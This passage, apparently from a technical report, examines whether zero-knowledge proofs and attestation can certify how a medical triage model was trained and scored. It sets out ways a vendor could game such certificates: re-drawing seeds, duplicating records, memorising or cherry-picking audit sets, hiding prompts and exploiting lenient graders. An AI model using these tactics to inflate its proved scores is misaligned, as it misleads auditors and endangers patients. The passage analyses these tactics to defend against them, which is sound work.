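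*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues) compares the parties and methods that could supply the randomness. The costs in the table below come from that comparison, and the last column shows what a determined vendor could still do.

| Source of the randomness | Cost | How the vendor can still try again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | None | It trains in private with as many seeds as it likes |
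| The hospital | It must take part before training, and the vendor would have to retrain for every buyer | It asks for another seed, which the hospital would notice |
| A public beacon that issues random numbers | Dependence on an outside service and trust in it | It posts several commitments and keeps the one that gets the best draw |
| A hash of the commitment | No outside service | It redraws the random string inside the commitment, which changes the hash but not the data |
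| A hash of the data | A costly extra proof that the hash belongs to the committed data | It changes a trivial detail in one record |

ZkAudit relies on a public source of randomness to order the training data. If none is available, it derives the order from the root of a Merkle tree over the committed data, which lets the vendor redraw the order. In the protocol by Lycklama and colleagues, the participants jointly draw the randomness and then commit to it.

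How much repeated tries help is easy to calculate. If a fraction p of all seeds gives the vendor what it wants, then k tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each draw succeeds with probability p = 1/1000, at least one of 1,000 draws succeeds about 63% of the time. Slow proofs do little to deter repeated draws, because the vendor has to prove only the run it submits. If a proof takes a thousand times as long as the training, as with VeriLoRA, a thousand unproven runs take about as long as one proof. A buyer who uses a beacon can limit repeated draws by accepting only one commitment, registered in the vendor's name before the beacon's draw.

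Melissaris and colleagues avoid the issue in another way, since their relation contains no seed. The vendor can still choose the number of trees or the learning rate. These settings are public, so the hospital can check whether they are unusual, but it can't see how many combinations the vendor tried.

Tan and colleagues propose to drop the training procedure from the proof and to prove something about its result. Their method works for models whose error, as a function of the weights, is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point w*. This includes regularised logistic regression. Whatever the seed, good training ends up close to w*, so the prover shows that its weights w are close to it. Nobody needs to know w* for this. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights with strength λ, makes the bowl steep enough that the slope at any point is at least λ times the distance to the bottom. Turned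 round, this gives

distance from w to w* ≤ (slope at w) / λ.

With λ = 0.5 and a slope of 0.001, the weights are at most 0.002 from the best ones. The prover computes the slope from the committed data and proves in zero knowledge that it is small. The statement's size doesn't depend on how long training took, and its circuit was up to 246 times smaller than one that checks the whole run.

In tests on five real datasets, models within the bound kept nearly all of the best model's confident predictions, so a vendor gains little by trying many seeds. But the committed data determine which model is best. If the vendor fabricates patient records, the proof shows that its model is very close to the best possible model for those fabricated records.

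### One record per person

Differential privacy shows how a correct proof can fail to deliver a guarantee even when every record is real. It limits how much one record can affect the trained model, so that nobody can learn much about a patient by studying the weights. Training satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

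Pr[Train(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Train(D′) is in S].

With ε = 1, including one visit in the data makes no outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely. Practical versions add a small extra term to this bound.

The standard training method does this in two steps. For each record in a batch, it calculates how the record would change the weights and caps the length of that change at C. It then sums the changes and adds random noise in proportion to C, enough to mask any one record. The noise also makes the model less accurate, so a provider would prefer to add less. Systems such as VeriDP and Confidential-DPproof let a provider prove that it capped the changes and added the declared noise. According to Liang and colleagues, proofs like Confidential-DPproof take around 100 hours for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images.

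The definition protects individual records, so a patient gets the same protection only if each patient has one record. In the vendor's dataset each record is a visit, and someone with a chronic illness may come to the emergency department ten times. Those visits can shift the sum by 10C, while the noise is only enough to mask a shift of C. Removing this patient means changing ten records, and each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by e^ε. For ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient is therefore a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, instead of 2.7. The actual leak may be much smaller, but the certificate no longer rules out a large one.

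A proof of training can be valid even when some people's privacy is much weaker than certified. This can happen without any dishonesty, but Luck and colleagues show that a provider can also cause it by entering those people's records several times. The proof remains valid because the training ran exactly as declared. Better randomness wouldn't prevent this. Luck and colleagues find that Confidential-DPproof is vulnerable to the attack, although Tan and colleagues list it among the systems that involve the verifier in choosing the randomness.

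An audit function could search the committed data for identical records, but a vendor could evade it by changing a pulse from 88 to 89. The function would also miss the patient with ten genuine visits, whose records all differ. Grouping the records by patient number and capping each patient's total change at C is more thorough. This protects people instead of visits if the patient numbers are right, but someone who went to three hospitals may have three numbers, and the vendor could assign new ones. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record, but they leave an efficient and provably secure version to future work.

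## When can a test score be proved correct and still mislead?

A hospital that cannot find out where the training data came from may decide it doesn't need to know. If the triage model really labels 94% of patients correctly, it matters less whether the vendor trained it on real or invented visits. The hospital is then relying mainly on the vendor's second claim, the score. A proof can show that the score is correct for the committed model and audit set. Whether the score predicts how the model will perform on the hospital's own patients depends on how the vendor obtained the audit cases, who wrote the answers, and what else the model received with each case.

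### How a provider proves a score

In the system that South and colleagues built, the vendor would go through four steps:

1. It saves the model in a standard file format. Software translates the file into a circuit, a long list of equations that hold only for a correct run of the model. The software also produces a proving key for the vendor and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The vendor runs the model on each audit case in the ordinary way and records the answer.
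3. For each case, it proves that weights with the hash H(W) turn this input into this answer. The hash does the job of the commitment c_W.
4. It publishes the score together with the proofs.

The vendor can publish the proofs as a bundle, which shows the model's answer to every case. Anyone can then calculate the score, as well as figures the vendor didn't advertise, such as the error rate among older patients. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where a good overall figure can hide much better results for white and male faces. Alternatively, the vendor can wrap everything in one further proof that reveals only the score. This stops a competitor from training a copycat model on the answers, but the hospital can't see how results differ between groups.

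Proving one answer took 0.3 seconds for a neural network with 3,600 parameters and 2.9 seconds for a small random forest, a model made of many decision trees. At those speeds, proving 2,000 audit cases would take the vendor about ten minutes for the neural network and a little over an hour and a half for the random forest. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, proving took 46 minutes per token (a word or part of a word) and needed a proving key of 219 gigabytes. Checking that proof took less than three seconds. Later systems such as zkLLMPoT handle far larger models.

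The hash also exposes a provider that switches models after the test. South and colleagues call this a "Volkswagen scenario", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. For example, a vendor might fine-tune a model for safety, report the safety results, and then serve customers the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better.

South and colleagues also describe a fraud that their scheme does not catch. A provider can train a model to do well on the benchmark and then serve that same model, which passes every check but may still be "fundamentally bad".

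### One audit set and the whole population

An extreme case is a model that stores the 2,000 audit cases with their correct labels. When a patient matches a stored case exactly, it returns the stored label, and otherwise it answers "not urgent". It scores 100% on the audit set. If one in five of the hospital's patients is urgent, it is right for 80% of new patients and misses every urgent one.

The proof of the 100% score is valid. The circuit reveals the general type of model, so the hospital might notice a table with 2,000 entries. But a large neural network can memorise the cases in its weights, which stay hidden. This can also happen by accident, if audit cases get into the training data.

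Luck and colleagues express the problem as a gap between two statements. Let h be the model, S an audit set, and t the highest error rate that the auditor accepts. A proof of accuracy certifies

f(h, S) = 1, which means that h gets at most a fraction t of the cases in S wrong.

The auditor wants to know about D, the distribution that future patients come from:

F(h) = 1, which means that Pr[f(h, S′) = 1] > p for a fresh audit set S′ drawn from D.

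The auditor chooses the probability p, for instance 90%. If t is 6% and each audit set has 2,000 cases, a model that is right for 95% of all patients would pass about 98% of fresh audits, so F is true of it. The answer-key model would almost never pass a fresh audit, so F is false of it, although f is true on the one set it has memorised.

Soundness doesn't close this gap, because the statement that the vendor proves is only about S.

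Luck and colleagues define a game to find out how large the gap can be. The attacker sees the audit set before choosing a model and its training data. The attacker wins if the model passes the audit, fails on the population, and serves the attacker's own purpose. Their example is an insurer that wants to deny more than 90% of claims and still pass an accuracy audit.

In experiments with decision trees, a provider could certify an accuracy of over 99% for a model that was right on less than 30% of fresh samples from the same distribution, which is worse than chance on yes-or-no questions. A proof of training would not have prevented this, because it doesn't restrict which data the provider uses. The attack can also work when the provider knows only part of the audit set. The evidence for neural networks is still preliminary.

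Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and found six of them at least partly exposed:

- **Exposed:** Confidential-PROFITT certifies that a decision tree is fair, but assumes that the provider commits to its training data honestly. P2NIA, another fairness scheme, lets the provider supply the audit data. Confidential-DPproof is open to the attack with repeated records described earlier.
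- **Exposed if the audit set is public:** zkCNN, ezDPS and a decision-tree scheme by Jiaheng Zhang and others all prove accuracy. Their descriptions don't settle when the provider gets to see the audit set, and they mention public datasets as an option.
- **Resistant:** In a scheme by Daniel Kang and others, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test. FairProof issues a separate fairness certificate for every answer, so it needs no audit set, but it guarantees nothing before deployment. OATH can fall back on checking fairness over the questions that real clients ask.

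Luck and colleagues picked the nine as illustrations, so six out of nine is not a failure rate for the whole field. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since their co-author Nicolas Papernot also co-wrote Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof.

Luck and colleagues stress that the earlier proofs are technically correct. Each scheme proves what it claims about the data it was given, and the mistake is to read f as F. Even the resistant schemes guarantee only the particular cases they check. To infer F from f, the auditor has to draw the audit set after the provider commits to the model, and then allow for sampling error.

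### The best of many tests

A vendor can also get a flattering score from a model that has never seen the audit cases. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 80% and an audit set has 400 cases. The score depends partly on luck, and its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

or 2 percentage points. About two thirds of all audit sets would give a score between 78% and 82%.

Now suppose the vendor draws 20 separate sets, runs the model on all of them, and shows the hospital only the one with the highest score. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The vendor's best score therefore averages 80 + 1.87 × 2, or about 83.7%. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

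| Audit sets tried | Average best score, 400 cases each | Average best score, 2,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 85.0% | 82.2% |

This trick raises the score less when audit sets are larger, and each extra try helps less than the one before. But the table covers only a vendor that accepts or rejects whole sets, and a vendor that chooses individual cases can raise the score much further. The 20 sets of 400 contain 8,000 cases, of which the model gets about 6,400 right. The vendor can pick 400 of those successes and prove a score of 100%, or replace 24 of them with failures for a more believable 94%.

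The hospital may not be able to detect such a set by checking whether it looks unusual. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that a subset chosen to make an unfair system look fair can still pass standard tests of whether it resembles the full data. The commitment doesn't prevent this kind of selection, because the vendor can try all the candidate sets before committing to one.

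The arithmetic is the same when a provider tries 20 versions of a model on a single test, except that the versions may differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck on the test adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and the best of 20 lies about 5.3 points above the average. On average, half of that lead is due to luck, and any lead would be entirely due to luck if the versions were equally good.

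Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models, became the subject of a public dispute about how much of such a lead is real. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that a few providers had been able to test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. The researchers also used a simulation to argue that this kind of selection can raise a rating by about 100 points.

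*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. By LMArena's analysis, a provider that tests 50 versions gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks as voting continues. LMArena adds that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows. LMArena also promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes if more than ten versions had been tested privately in parallel.

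Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. LMArena has a good point about the size of the effect. The gain from selection is proportional to the spread of scores, so assuming a spread determines the result. But its main defence, that new votes keep coming in, doesn't apply to a proved score such as the vendor's 83.7% on 400 committed cases, which will be the same in two years.

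Fresh votes also don't correct for what providers learn from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all its data. When they trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The objection is fair, but it is less reassuring for a hospital, whose vendor is also offering a fixed set of questions.

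Cryptographic proofs would have solved one problem that Singh and colleagues raise, which is that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the version the public could use. A published hash of the weights would let users check this, but it would not reveal the other versions a provider had tried. To expose those, Singh and colleagues want a rule that no provider may withdraw a score after submission. LMArena could enforce such a rule because every test ran on its site. The hospital could not enforce it that way, because the vendor runs its tests on its own computers.

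### Tests with wrong answers

An audit set can contain mistakes even if it is fixed in advance and independent of the model. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair programs with 500 real software problems, and automatic checks decide whether each repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

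That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. If the checks rejected every correct repair to those 82, a perfect programmer would score 84%. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to examine problems that models were failing.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The two faults can reinforce each other. An overly narrow check will usually still accept the original repair, because somebody wrote it with that repair in mind. It then passes a model that remembers the original and fails one that works out a different but equally good repair.

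FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers few people can check, also contained errors. Epoch AI, which maintains it, released a corrected version in June 2026, and its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. If a provider had proved its score on either test before these errors were found, the proof would have certified the faulty score. It would still be valid today, because it concerned only the old answers.

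Errors in triage labels can even make the worse model score higher. Suppose 5% of the audit labels are wrong because nurses overlooked heart attacks in older women with unusual symptoms and recorded "not urgent". A model that judges every patient correctly scores 95%, while one that has learned to repeat the nurses' mistakes scores 100%. A hospital that compares the two proved scores would buy the model that overlooks these heart attacks.

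If the vendor has published a bundle of proofs with the model's answer to every case, anyone with corrected labels can recalculate the score in minutes. If it has published a single aggregated proof that reveals only the total, the hospital can get a corrected score only if the vendor agrees to make a new proof.

### Prompts and graders

If the triage model is a language model, its answer depends on more than the weights and the patient's details. The provider normally puts a system prompt in front of every question, a standing instruction that users don't see. The model also uses random numbers to choose among likely words. Write W for the weights, p for the system prompt, u for what the nurse enters and r for the random numbers. The answer is then

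y = M(W, p, u, r),

and H(W) fixes only the first of these four inputs.

The vendor might show the hospital 500 questions that it says came from nurses, each with a good answer and a valid proof. The proofs establish that the model can give these answers to these questions, but not that nurses wrote the questions, which could have come from the vendor's marketing department.

South and colleagues add that if the provider makes the proof after giving the answer, it shows only that the provider has a model that can produce the answer, not that this model served it at the time. This matters little to a hospital that kept its own record of the answer, but more to a regulator who gets the whole conversation from the provider.

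The system prompt p is a harder problem if the vendor regards it as a trade secret. South and colleagues make all inputs public. If the vendor instead hides p inside the proof, the proof shows only that there is some p for which the model returns y. The vendor could then use a different p for each audit case and even write the correct label into it.

To prevent this, the relation has to include a commitment to p and require the same p for every case. The hospital would also have to see the same commitment in the proofs for bedside answers. Otherwise, the vendor could switch to a cheaper prompt there without changing H(W).

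The random numbers r allow another round of selection. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on each try. The vendor knows the correct labels, so it can run each case three times and keep a correct answer whenever there is one. At least one of three tries succeeds with probability

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936,

which turns a model with 60% accuracy into one with a proved score of about 94%. The nurse, who doesn't know the right answer, gets one try. The relation therefore has to fix r in advance, just as a proof of training has to fix the seed.

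Differences in how a test is run already cause disputes over scores. Reiter (2025), in *good leaderboards gamed*, recounts that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower numbers than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes this to OpenAI having adjusted how it ran the test. He calls the adjustment gaming but allows that it might be justified. If Cuadron and OpenAI had both proved every answer, both scores could have been valid, and readers would still have had to compare the two set-ups.

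If the model writes a recommendation for the nurse instead of a label such as "urgent", the relation also needs a grader. South and colleagues discuss this for a programming test in which the grader runs the code the model wrote. If the provider publishes the code, anyone can run it and check the grade. To keep the code secret, the provider has to prove in zero knowledge that it ran correctly and gave the right output, which is much harder.

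When the grader is a language model, a proof can also cover its computation and show that this grader gave these marks, but not that the marks were right. Suppose the triage model's recommendations are right in 80% of cases, and the grader accepts all of these and also 30% of the wrong ones. The score is 80 + 0.3 × 20, or 86%. If the vendor then trains the model to write in a style that the grader is more likely to accept, the grader may accept 70% of the wrong ones. The score rises to 94%, although the model's recommendations are still right in only 80% of cases.

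People are also open to persuasion. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) discusses the findings of Singh and colleagues and concludes that vote-based leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. Rewarding persuasiveness is dangerous in triage, because a nurse who finds a wrong recommendation convincing will follow it.

The hospital can measure a grader's leniency by having its own doctors re-mark some of the answers. Suppose they check a random sample of 200 accepted answers and find 30 wrong. Then only about 85% of the accepted answers are right, and the true score is about 0.94 × 0.85, or 80%, rather than the proved 94%. The doctors have to read the answers they check, so a vendor that otherwise reveals only the final score has to let them see those answers.

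## What can attestation add, and where does it stop?

So far the vendor has chosen every input, and nobody else has vouched for any of them. An attestation is a signed statement by another person, institution or device about where data came from or which program handled them. If the hospital that treated a patient signs the record of the visit, the vendor can no longer write that record itself.

To sign a record, the signer uses a private key to compute a short string σ from it. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check σ against the record. Nobody can feasibly produce a σ that passes this check without the private key, so a valid signature is good evidence that someone with access to that key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the bytes describe a real patient, which depends on the person who signed them.

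It also matters which data the source hospital signs. If it signs only the pulse and the temperature, the vendor can attach any age and any label for whether the patient was urgent. Often nobody knows the correct label until days after the visit, so the hospital would have to sign it later, together with something that ties it to the original record.

### Signatures inside the proof

The buyer can't check the signatures directly, because the vendor won't show the records. The vendor can instead prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature for each one. Let the training data D consist of records d_1 to d_n, and let K be a public list of keys that belong to approved hospitals. The training statement then grows as follows:

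- Public: the commitments c_D and c_W, the program Train, and the list K.
- Hidden: everything that was hidden before, plus a signature σ_i and a key k_i for each record.
- Relation: all the earlier equations hold, and for every i, the key k_i is in K and σ_i is a valid signature on d_i under k_i.

A vendor that made up its patients has no signatures for them. Its statement is now false, so it can't produce a proof that the buyer accepts. The buyer learns that every record came from somebody on the list, but not which record came from whom.

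Cryptographers worked on such proofs well before they could prove the training of a neural network. In ADSNARK, which Backes, Barbosa, Fiore and Reischuk presented in 2015, a trusted source signs some data, the recipient computes something from them, and a third party checks the result without contacting the source. For instance, an electricity meter could sign its readings, and a household could prove that its bill is correct without revealing when anyone was at home.

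The obvious way to build this is to translate the signature check into equations and add them to the proof, but that takes a lot of computation because signature schemes use arithmetic that suits proof systems badly. ADSNARK handles the authentication outside those equations. The ADSNARK paper reports that the system computed proofs up to 25 times faster than a comparable construction on top of Pinocchio, an earlier proof system.

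A source can also reduce the proving work by building a Merkle tree over its 200,000 records and signing only the root. The vendor then proves one signature and about 400,000 hash operations, half for the records and half for the rest of the tree. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that one hash operation takes about 75 equations with a hash designed for proof systems and about 7,500 with SHA-256, a standard hash in ordinary software. At the speed they assume, a million equations per second on one graphics processor, the tree would take about 30 seconds with the first and at least 50 minutes with the second. Both are practical, but hospitals that already sign their records with standard software would give the vendor the slower version.

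A signature on the root also covers the whole set of records, so a vendor that has to use that set can't drop any of them. If the source signed each record separately, the vendor could still drop the 300 audit visits that its model got wrong. Even with a signed root, the source can leave records out before it signs.

### Was the model trained on the signed data?

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, apply this idea to language models in medicine. Their example is a doctor who asks about the life expectancy of breast cancer patients at a particular hospital and wants the answer to come from a model trained on that hospital's records. The protocol has four steps:

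1. An authority, such as the hospital, builds a hash tree over each of its datasets. It signs a package that contains the root, some administrative identifiers and a list of attributes such as "cancer" or "age 65+".
2. The authority gives the dataset and the signed package to the model provider. The provider checks the signature and fine-tunes a public or private base model on the data.
3. For each layer of the model, the provider computes ΔW, the difference between the new weights and the old ones. It multiplies ΔW by a vector v of random-looking numbers, which it derives from secrets inside its commitments to the package and the signature. The result, B = ΔW · v, is a single number that serves as a fingerprint of the change.
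4. With each answer to a user, the provider proves that the signature is valid, that it computed the differences and fingerprints correctly, and that a hash links the package to this question and this answer.

The system is fast because it doesn't prove any training step. Namazi and colleagues report that it generates a proof in under a second. They also claim that a valid proof implies that the authorised data influenced the model.

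The listed checks do not seem to support that claim. Suppose a layer has two weights, honest fine-tuning changes them by ΔW = (2, −1), and v = (5, 3). The fingerprint is 2 × 5 − 1 × 3 = 7. Now suppose the provider fine-tunes on different data instead of the signed dataset and gets ΔW = (4, 0). The fingerprint is 20. The provider computed it correctly, and the signature on the unused dataset is still valid, so every equation holds. The fingerprint can distinguish one weight change from another, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

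For the triage model, the vendor would therefore need both the signature and a proof of training that refers to the same data. If the buyer also cares about the data behind the base model, that data would need signatures too.

### Two commitments to one table

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines the two. It starts from a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank may break data protection law if it hands its records to an auditor as evidence. To avoid this, Sharma's protocol has the bank post a commitment to its records on a public ledger before the training. The company posts a commitment to its training data and later submits a proof. The auditor uses the commitments and the proof to check that each training step was correct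 and whether each training record is in the bank's set.

The second check uses zero-knowledge sets, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian. It lets someone commit to a set and later prove that an item is or isn't in it, without revealing anything about the other items.

The protocol covers linear and logistic regression. On a dataset of credit card customers with 23 features, proving a training step took up to about 3 seconds and checking it took about half a second. The membership check adds 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per record, regardless of the dataset's size. For 200,000 emergency visits, that would come to about 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes. In Sharma's tests with different mixtures of data, the audit correctly identified whether each record came from the bank.

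The triage vendor could use the same protocol to show that its data were authorised. A group of source hospitals would post the commitment, and the vendor would show that all its records are in the hospitals' set. The protocol suits this purpose better than its original one because it detects only exact matches. A thief can evade the original check by changing a customer's income by one dollar, since the altered record no longer matches any in the bank's set. But if the vendor changes a pulse from 88 to 89, the record fails the check and the buyer notices.

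Sharma describes the most urgent problem for future work as the lack of anything in the protocol that forces the proof of training and the membership check to use the same data. The training data can be pictured as a table with a row for each patient and a column for each feature. The proof of training uses commitments to the columns, because a training step works on one feature across many patients. The membership check uses commitments to the rows, because it looks up one patient at a time. The vendor could commit to the rows of a table of real, authorised patients and to the columns of a table it made up, train on the invented table, and pass both checks. Sharma explicitly assumes that this doesn't happen.

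Mathematics can probably close this gap. After the vendor has committed to both versions of the table, somebody draws a random number r_i for each row and s_j for each column. Each version's total is the sum of its entries X_ij, each multiplied by r_i × s_j. If the versions differ by δ in a single entry, the totals differ by r_i × s_j × δ, which is zero only if r_i or s_j is zero. When the random numbers come from a field with about 2^255 elements, as in Sharma's protocol, the totals of two different versions practically never match, whether the versions differ in one entry or many. The difficulty is running this test on the commitments without revealing the totals or slowing down the proof too much.

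No test of this kind helps if the authority commits to records of invented patients. Namazi and colleagues explicitly assume an honest authority.

### Who issues the keys?

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their own record, which would put the signing keys with patients instead of institutions. The provider would prove that every training record carries a different individual's signature, so it couldn't include anyone's record twice.

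Their sketch doesn't settle where the keys come from. Anyone can make a key pair in a fraction of a second without proving their identity, so a vendor that can invent 200,000 patients can also give each of them a key. To prevent this, somebody has to confirm that each key belongs to a different living person. A national identity scheme or a health insurer could publish a commitment to a list of such keys, and the vendor would prove that every record uses a key from the list and that no key appears twice. The buyer then has to trust whoever publishes the list not to register people who don't exist or register anyone twice.

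A patient's signature is also better evidence of consent than of accuracy, because most patients can't tell whether the pulse in their medical record is right. Patients who arrive unconscious can't sign at all, so if the vendor may train only on signed records, it loses many of the most urgent cases. Requiring signatures therefore makes the data less representative, even though it makes them more genuine. If each person may contribute only one record, a patient with ten visits has to choose one or have somebody merge them.

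Institutions are therefore the more practical signers for triage data. They can lie too, but the buyer can limit what a single dishonest institution achieves. Suppose 20 hospitals each sign 100 of the 2,000 audit cases, and the vendor proves these counts along with its score of 94%. One hospital has taken a bribe and signed 100 invented cases that the model is certain to get right. The model then got at least 1,780 of the other 1,900 cases right, or 93.7%. In general, if a fraction q of the audit cases is fake and the score is s, the accuracy on the real ones is at least

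(s − q) / (1 − q).

With ten dishonest hospitals, q is 0.5 and the bound falls to 88%. Without signatures, q could be 1, and the buyer would learn nothing from the score. There is no such simple bound for training data, because a few false records can affect a model's outputs for everyone.

The bound also assumes that the hospitals act independently. If the vendor pays each of them per signed record, all 20 have the same reason to be lenient about what they sign.

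### Signed at the moment of capture

A hospital signs data after its staff have typed it, but a device can sign a measurement as it takes it, before anyone handles the data. The best-developed example is photography. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations support a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera that follows the standard attaches a manifest to each picture, containing a hash of the image and statements about it, such as which device took it and when. The camera signs the manifest with a private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the manufacturer. Editing software can add a record of later changes.

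If someone later changes a pixel without recording the edit, the hash no longer matches, and if they change the time in the manifest, the signature fails. But the signature covers only the data that left the sensor and the statements the camera attached to them. Suppose someone photographs a generated picture of a flood displayed on a good monitor. The camera records the light correctly, the manifest gives the right time and device, and the signature is valid, even though there was no flood. A camera that also measured distance could detect the flat screen, though an attacker would then try to deceive the distance sensor.

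The same gap exists in a hospital. A pulse meter could sign "118 beats per minute, 03:12, device 4471", and the signature would be just as valid if a nurse had clipped the meter to her own finger. To connect the reading to a patient, someone has to vouch that the meter was on that patient's finger.

Signing devices also have bugs. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the C2PA certificates it had issued for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture it hadn't taken. Revoking a key stops further abuse but casts doubt on everything honest users signed with it. For a dataset, a dated commitment reduces the damage. If the source hospitals posted their root in March and a key leaked in June, nobody could have used the leaked key to add records to the March dataset.

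### Letting a processor vouch for the program

A trusted execution environment can attest to how a program handled data. It is a mode in which a processor isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. Suppose the hospital and the vendor agree on a program that runs the triage model on an audit set and outputs the score. An audit would then go through four stages:

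1. **Measure.** The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads it. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. **Run.** The vendor sends in its weights and the hospital sends in its audit cases, both encrypted so that only the isolated program can read them. The program computes the score.
3. **Sign.** The processor signs a report with the measurement and the score. It uses a key that the manufacturer has certified and that never leaves the chip.
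4. **Check.** The hospital verifies the signature and the manufacturer's certificate. It also compares the measurement with the hash of the program it agreed to.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford, 2025) proposes this arrangement for AI safety tests. The provider keeps its model confidential and the auditor keeps its test questions confidential, although neither trusts the other. Users can later verify that they are using the model that passed the audit. The paper's prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

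The processor runs the program itself instead of proving every multiplication, so this approach can handle models far too large for today's zero-knowledge proofs, but the hospital has to trust the chip. Namazi and colleagues object that such environments concentrate trust in one place and are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a handful of companies make the chips, which they consider a liability for international agreements because states may not want to depend on any single firm's supply chain.

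In 2025, researchers with physical access to machines extracted the keys that processors use to sign such reports. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a customer who rents a computer in a guarded data centre. It is less reassuring if the triage vendor owns the machine and keeps it in its own basement, because the vendor is the party the hospital wants to check. The hospital should insist on a machine that neither side controls.

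Even a perfect chip attests only to the program and its output. If the vendor supplies the audit cases, it can invent patients and the chip will still sign the correctly computed score. The advantage over a plain proof is that the program can collect its own inputs. It could log in to a source hospital's server and download the visits, which gives the same kind of evidence as a web-session proof. It could also be written to run only once, or to require the same system prompt for every case, as long as the operator can't restart it with a clean memory. The hospital has to read the program to know which of these rules it enforces, because the measurement shows only which program ran.

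### Taps on the network

For large training runs, a further question is whether the run took place at all. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way for governments to check claims about the training of the most powerful models, such as how much computing power a company used. Before training, the company would publish hashes of its dataset, its starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. But all of these commitments come from the company, and the researchers point out that it could fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations" that never happened.

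They therefore add evidence from devices that the company doesn't own. A large model trains on many machines, which exchange numbers over a network at every step. The auditor installs taps on the cables between the machines. These are passive devices that copy the traffic and hash it. They don't need to interpret the numbers, since the auditor later compares only the hashes with the company's account.

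Suppose machine 1 computes the first half of the model and sends its results to machine 2. After the company's record is frozen, the auditor reveals a random choice of steps and of numbers within them. The company repeats those steps and proves in zero knowledge that each chosen number follows from the committed data and weights. It also proves that the same number is at the right position in the message that the tap hashed. A company that invented its records would have had to send matching traffic through the cables at the time, which would have required most of the computation anyway.

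The taps also make it harder to hide extra training. If the company declares 100,000 steps and the taps observe 130,000 rounds of communication, the auditor only has to compare two numbers. Undeclared data show up in the random checks. If the company trains on α times as much data as it committed to, only a fraction 1/α of the steps use committed data, so Q random checks expose it with probability

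1 − α^(−Q).

For twice the declared data, seven checks are enough for 99%.

All this works only if rerunning a training step gives exactly the same numbers as the original, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. When Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues enforced this for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors, training slowed by 1.6% to 8.2%. Most of the rest has been designed but not built. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable version is about three years away. Nobody has built an open, verifiable tap that can hash traffic at the required speed. Nor has anyone proved the backward half of a training step for a full language model in the arithmetic that processors actually use. The taps monitor only traffic between machines, not between the processors inside one. The security analysis also leaves open what happens if the company compromises a tap or colludes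 with whoever runs it.

None of this shows where the data came from. The company computes the hash of its own dataset, and invented records cause the same kind of traffic as real ones. The proposal does allow claims about content, such as that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the data. Such a classifier can be used to search for forbidden material, but not to check whether the patient in a plausible record exists.

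Taps would be of little use for the triage model, because the hospital doubts whether the patients exist, and taps can't show that. A model for 200,000 rows of vital signs can also train on a single computer, so there may be no cable between machines to tap. Training it is so cheap that faking the run would save the vendor almost nothing.

### Attestation and the three properties

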